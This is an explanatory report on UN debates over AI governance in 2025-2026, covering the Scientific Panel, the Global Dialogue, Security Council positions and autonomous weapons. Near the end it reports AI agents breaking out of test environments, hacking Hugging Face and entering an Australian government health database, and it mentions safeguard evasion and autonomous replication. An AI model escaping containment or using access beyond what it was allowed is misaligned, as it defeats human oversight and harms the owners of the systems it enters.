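The United States did not request a vote when the General Assembly created the two bodies, and the Assembly's record shows that it adopted the resolution without one. The United States could have requested a vote, as it did that day on a resolution about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Four weeks later, Kratsios gave his speech to the Council, and the UN formally launched the Dialogue the following day.

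### From the vote to the first Dialogue

The United States made its opposition to the Panel formal on 12 February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the Panel's members. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that there were more than 2,600 candidates. The United States asked for a recorded vote and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* reports that American allies in Europe and Asia voted for the Panel, as did Russia and China.

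The vote was an imperfect measure of support for global governance. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the member Russia had nominated, citing his links to a state-owned bank. Britain voted in favour but wanted the Panel's members to publish how they weigh evidence and handle disagreement.

The American representative called both the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She said the UN should focus on its core missions, such as peace and security, and not "attempt to regulate or stifle" technology. The Panel had no power to regulate anything, so her objection went further than a rejection of centralized control. Later that month, in New Delhi, Kratsios rejected global governance of AI altogether and accused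 the Dialogue of keeping up "a general atmosphere of fear".

Bengio co-chairs the Panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. Its members first met on 3 March. Their preliminary report of 1 July covers seven areas, from the science of AI to the economy, human rights and child safety. The Panel said governments face a dilemma because they need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late.

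The report supports the African ministers on one important point, finding that the divide between countries comes from unequal power to influence how AI develops, as well as from unequal access to it. Ressa went further. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes her as saying that the forces driving AI were "not the forces that will deliver its benefits", which contradicts Kratsios's first premise. But she and Bengio declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the Panel's work, and the Panel has so far kept to the limit the Assembly set.

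The first Dialogue followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. All 193 UN members could attend, and 163 sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first, which suggests that many governments worried more about being left out of AI than about losing control of it.

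The United States took part in the meeting. Katie Strickland, an adviser in Kratsios's office, spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. The co-chairs' summary included calls for more computing power, skills and cooperation, but the meeting produced no binding rules. Some participants in the forum that Tanner and colleagues describe found the discussion abstract, while others thought it was the first real chance for developing countries to shape the direction of AI governance.

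### A proposal with more power

In September 2026, twenty countries, including Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye, proposed something closer to what Kratsios had rejected. They asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and call states together when AI reached certain levels of capability. BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) reported that they were responding to cases in which AI systems had got round safeguards and entered real computer networks.

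Verification, which Bengio had also asked for, would make this institution stronger than the Panel or the Dialogue. The twenty governments left open the details that would determine whether it amounted to centralized control. An inspector who needs a country's consent and can only publish findings has much less power than one who can shut down a data centre.

On the day the statement appeared, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States opposed any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Kratsios returned to the Security Council the next day and said international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). China remained open to international oversight within the UN, as The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported.

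The United States was still willing to make agreements about AI. Around the same time, it reached a narrow deal with China on AI incidents, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The deal fits Kratsios's preference for cooperation between sovereign governments, and it could reduce the danger of a misunderstanding between the two leading AI powers. But other countries have no say in it. The next session of the Dialogue, where they can discuss common priorities with both powers, is in New York in May 2027.

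## Whether the Security Council should act on AI

By the time the Council met, the General Assembly had created two forums on AI, but neither may deal with military uses. Many speakers said AI was already changing war. They disagreed about whether the Council, whose decisions can bind every UN member, should respond itself or leave the matter to bodies where all states have a seat.

### Russia's objection

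Russia was the only Council member to argue that the Council should not take up AI. According to the United Nations transcript, its representative could not see how "the generic topic of artificial intelligence" fitted the Council's mandate. Russia also argued that too many of the Council's fifteen members are Western, so the countries that lead in AI might use the Council to impose rules that protect their lead.

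Russia preferred to discuss AI in bodies open to every state. In its view, a new UN mechanism on digital security could discuss AI-enabled cyberattacks, and military AI could go to the UN Disarmament Commission and the group of government experts in Geneva that discusses lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Since these bodies had not yet agreed even on terminology, Russia concluded that moving the subject to the Council was "at the very least premature".

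Russia welcomed the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, and wanted the UN to coordinate international work on AI. But it attacked the AI summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris as exclusive, and asked who would decide which uses of AI were "responsible".

Russia is right that AI in general is too broad a subject for the Council, which should not regulate medical software, for example. But the UN Charter does not list threats to the peace, and the Council decides case by case what counts as one. It could treat an AI-enabled attack on a country's power grid as a threat without deciding that AI as such belongs on its agenda.

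The complaint about membership has some basis too. Six of the Council's fifteen members in 2025 belonged to NATO, compared with about one in six UN members. But the West could not use the Council to impose rules on Russia, which can veto any resolution. Countries without a veto had more reason to worry, yet many of them asked the Council to do more on AI.

Governments can cite the lack of agreed terms to argue for or against Council action. The Geneva group first met in 2017 and works by consensus, so Russia or any other participant can hold up its conclusions. After eight years of talks without a definition, some governments will want more time and others a different forum.

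Brazil and India partly agreed with Russia. According to the United Nations transcript of the last sitting, Brazil's representative said the General Assembly remained "the appropriate forum for international policymaking in this area", but also wanted strict regulation of military AI. India wanted states to settle arms control questions in inclusive bodies such as the Disarmament Commission and the General Assembly. Neither claimed that AI was outside the Council's mandate. They were concerned about who writes general rules, and a government can share that concern and still expect the Council to respond to a crisis.

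### What the Council could add

France said the Council had "a specific role to play" on matters already within its mandate, such as preventing conflicts, keeping the peace and helping countries recover from war. It wanted the Council to stay in step with other UN work on AI. This position avoids most of Russia's objection, because the Council would be doing its usual job while taking account of new tools and dangers. China, which often sides with Russia in the Council, went further than France and called the Council's role in AI governance "indispensable".

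Guyana's foreign minister, Hugh Todd, gave a more practical reason. He said parties to conflicts had used AI to evade obligations the Council had imposed, including sanctions. He gave no examples, but if he is right, the Council can hardly leave the problem to the Disarmament Commission. Todd suggested the UN could also use AI to detect such evasion. Denmark described how software could combine data from satellites, drones and sensors, and alert UN staff when troops or artillery moved during a ceasefire.

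Vivian Balakrishnan, Singapore's foreign minister, was more worried about accidents. According to the UN transcript of the second sitting, he warned that an AI-related incident could lead to misunderstanding between states, then miscalculation, and finally open conflict. He did not rule out that the Council might have to coordinate the response.

He also argued that AI could weaken deterrence, which works only if each side believes that the other fears the consequences of war. Governments have always assumed that a human with "an instinctive value for life" was making the decisions on the other side. If they hand some of those decisions to software, they can no longer assume this.

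The Council can already deal with an escalating crisis, whatever its cause, but a crisis between automated systems may be over before fifteen ambassadors can meet and agree on anything. Singapore's argument is therefore strongest as a case for preparation, such as agreeing on how states will notify each other of accidents.

### The conflict between India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, fought for four days in May 2025. The fighting began when India struck targets in Pakistan after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan for the killings, and Pakistan denied any involvement.

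Khawaja Asif, Pakistan's defence minister, told the Council that the fighting was a warning about AI. He said one nuclear-armed state had, for the first time, used autonomous "loitering munitions" and fast "dual-capable" cruise missiles against another. A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. A dual-capable missile can carry either a nuclear or an ordinary warhead, so the country under attack cannot tell which is coming. Asif concluded that AI makes it easier to resort to force, leaves less time for diplomacy and combines physical attacks with cyberattacks and propaganda in unpredictable ways.

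Sibi George answered for India the next day but did not discuss the weapons. He accused "a country in our neighborhood" of sponsoring terrorism for decades while protected by its nuclear arms, and said states had to behave responsibly in all their policies, not just in their use of military AI. On the third day Pakistan replied by accusing India of state-sponsored terrorism and "reckless military adventurism".

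Asif offered little evidence about AI. A dual-capable missile is just as ambiguous with a simple guidance system, and he did not say what the drones had done autonomously. Without AI, India and Pakistan would still have nuclear weapons and a dispute over Kashmir, so the main threat came from the conflict.

But Asif's point about time holds no matter who was to blame. Missiles can travel between India and Pakistan in minutes, and software that recommends an immediate response would leave even less time to question a false alarm. Asif wanted states to communicate about using AI with nuclear weapons, which the two countries could do without first agreeing on who caused the war. Russia's complaint about membership also has some force here, since Pakistan had a vote on the Council and India could only ask to speak.

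There was a similar problem with Gaza. Brazil cited reports that militaries had used AI there to build target lists that may have included hundreds of civilians. Malaysia demanded "immediate and concrete actions" against Israel. Israel's representative regretted that some delegations had politicised the debate, and said AI could help armed forces comply with humanitarian law. Brazil pointed out that states are already responsible for violations that result from AI errors. A new rule about software would not have stopped the United States from vetoing a ceasefire in Gaza.

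### What governments asked the Council to do

Some governments wanted the Council to be better informed, while others wanted it to make law.

| Proposal | Put forward by | What the Council would need |
|---|---|---|
| Regular briefings on AI by the Secretary-General | Slovenia | A place in its programme; members cannot veto procedural decisions |
| An international group of experts on AI and peace | Burundi | A statement encouraging others to create it, or a resolution to do so itself |
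| Attention to AI in the mandates of peace operations | Burundi, Guyana | A resolution for each operation |
| Red lines for AI development | Guatemala | A statement for a political commitment, or a binding resolution for a prohibition |
| A measure to keep dangerous AI from terrorists | Morocco | A binding resolution, followed by national laws |
| Targeted sanctions for misuse of AI | Lithuania | A binding resolution and evidence against each target |

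The Council could have started Slovenia's proposed briefings almost at once. Switzerland reminded the Council that it had promised, in a presidential statement in October 2024, to take scientific developments into account more systematically. But regular briefings would have made AI a permanent subject for the Council, which Russia opposed.

Guatemala's foreign minister, Carlos Ramiro Martínez, gave three examples of possible red lines. One was helping to create weapons of mass destruction. Another was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better version of itself, which then designs a better one still. The third was autonomous replication, in which a system copies itself to other computers without human help.

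Governments would probably find it easiest to agree about weapons, because treaties already ban chemical and biological ones. Replication is also fairly easy to define, since a system either has or has not made an unauthorised copy of itself. Self-improvement is much harder to define, because companies such as Anthropic already use AI heavily in their research, and the Council would have to say how much of the work humans must still do.

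Morocco suggested an approach modelled on resolution 1540 for AI capabilities that could fall into the hands of terrorists and other non-state groups. The Council adopted that resolution unanimously in 2004. It requires every state to outlaw attempts by such groups to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control the materials needed to make them. Russia voted for it, so it has accepted before that the Council's fifteen members may make rules for every state when the danger is specific enough.

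AI is harder to control than nuclear material. Customs officers can look for uranium, but AI "has no physical borders", as Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, pointed out. States could at least require companies to guard their unreleased models.

Lithuania wanted sanctions against those who use AI to threaten international peace. The Council's targeted sanctions usually consist of travel bans and asset freezes. To impose them for a cyberattack or a disinformation campaign, the Council would first have to establish who was responsible. A permanent member could then veto the sanctions to protect itself or an ally. Russia, whose war in Ukraine took up much of Lithuania's speech, is a permanent member and would be the least likely to allow such sanctions.

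Poland's president, Karol Nawrocki, thought the Council could lead in developing rules for AI in war and enforce limits on its use against people. Fiji asked the Council to consider an intergovernmental process that would map the risks. Sierra Leone called for a worldwide survey of military AI, because there was little data on its use in conflicts. Such a survey would have helped the debate, where governments made serious accusations about AI with very little evidence.

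### Human control of weapons

Speakers seemed much closer to agreement on weapons. They repeatedly said that humans must control decisions to kill, but they differed over Guterres's proposal for a binding ban on lethal autonomous weapons in 2026.

Portugal strongly supported Guterres's call for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. Costa Rica and the International Committee of the Red Cross wanted a treaty as soon as possible, and the Holy See also called for an immediate moratorium on developing or using the weapons. France agreed that no weapon should make life-or-death decisions without any human control, but wanted the Geneva experts to continue their work beyond 2026, which in effect set aside Guterres's deadline. Thailand called non-binding guidelines "a practical first step". Kratsios did not mention autonomous weapons.

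China wanted to prevent the emergence of lethal autonomous weapons "that operate without human intervention". A ban worded this way could cover almost no weapons, because someone always has to switch a weapon on, and that might count as intervention.

Ukraine uses AI in its air defences and to withstand Russian electronic warfare, but Sybiha also quoted President Zelensky's appeal for global rules on AI in weapons. These positions are compatible, though Ukraine's experience shows that a broad ban would take away useful weapons. A drone that can finish an attack alone is still useful if Russia jams its radio link, but its operator has lost control of it. Cordula Droege, the Red Cross's chief legal officer, acknowledged this advantage and warned that users might be unable to predict or control what such a weapon did.

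States generally agreed on human control but left open what it requires. Costa Rica asked for "meaningful human control", Türkiye for "appropriate human involvement" and Malta for a "human in the loop". An officer might, for example, set an air-defence system to shoot down anything that enters a certain area at the speed of a missile during the next hour. The officer has chosen the place, the time and the kind of target, but the system selects each object it destroys. Türkiye could probably accept this, but Brazil might not, because it wanted a human to make the final decision on the selection of a target.

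Bulgaria supported a "two-tier approach", under which states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. They would still have to decide whether to prohibit or regulate the officer's system.

A treaty on autonomous weapons might also not cover software that only advises, including the kind that reportedly suggested targets in Gaza. Droege feared that commanders would "rubber stamp" its recommendations. She was sceptical of claims that new weapons would be more humane. In the First World War, she said, promoters described chemical weapons as more benign than artillery, and in the 1980s they described blinding lasers as less lethal than bullets. This history is a good reason to ask for evidence that AI could reduce harm to civilians, as Israel argued, though it does not disprove the argument. States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before armies had adopted them, through a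 protocol to the same convention that the Geneva experts now work under.

### The 2026 deadline

In November 2025 the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 156 to 5 for a resolution on autonomous weapons. The resolution urged the Geneva experts to finish the elements of an agreement with a view to future negotiations. The United States and Russia voted against it. In Geneva, either could block a treaty that most countries wanted. Supporters could negotiate one elsewhere, as governments did for landmines and cluster munitions, but probably without the leading military powers.

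The Assembly also arranged informal discussions in Geneva in 2026 on military AI more generally. The third REAIM summit, on responsible military AI, was due in September 2025 but was postponed to February 2026, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Spain hosted it in A Coruña. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed its declaration, compared with about 60 for the Seoul text in 2024. The United States and China did not endorse it, although it was not binding.

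The Geneva experts had until the convention's review conference in November 2026 to complete their work. On 24 November, Guterres told the Council that "killer robots must have no place in our future", as Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported. He was still asking governments to start negotiating a treaty, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), so his target was out of reach with five weeks of the year left.

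### The outcome and the Council's later meetings

The 2025 debate ended without a resolution or a presidential statement. Russia could have blocked either, and so could the United States.

AI came up at several Council meetings in the autumn of 2026. On 11 September, members were due to adopt their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) for that day reported tense negotiations over its wording on new technology and other issues. On 24 November, in an open debate on technology and conflict resolution, Guterres asked for common baselines for the most advanced AI systems and independent oversight of their risks, and said companies should be accountable for what they build.

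France had called a more specialised meeting on 23 September. According to the Center on International Cooperation, it was the Council's first on the safety of increasingly capable AI, including the possible loss of human control. France argued that the subject fell within the Council's mandate because AI was giving more people access to knowledge they could use for cyber, biological or chemical attacks. This argument was narrower and stronger than the one Russia had rejected a year earlier.

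New evidence also supported Singapore's warning. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open-source AI models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Australia, an American ally, had little reason to suspect an attack by Washington. But a rival that found an American AI agent in a military network might well suspect one, and would have to decide quickly whether the intrusion was an accident.

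The speakers included Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the head of Hugging Face. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Altman and Amodei also asked for ways to report incidents. Amodei suggested that states start with narrow agreements they could all support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. That ban overlaps with one of Guatemala's red lines.

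Russia remained wary. 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, report that Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to decide for itself how to keep AI under human control. At a meeting where three of the four invited speakers ran AI companies, he also said that any international dialogue had to be inclusive, based on consensus and between governments.
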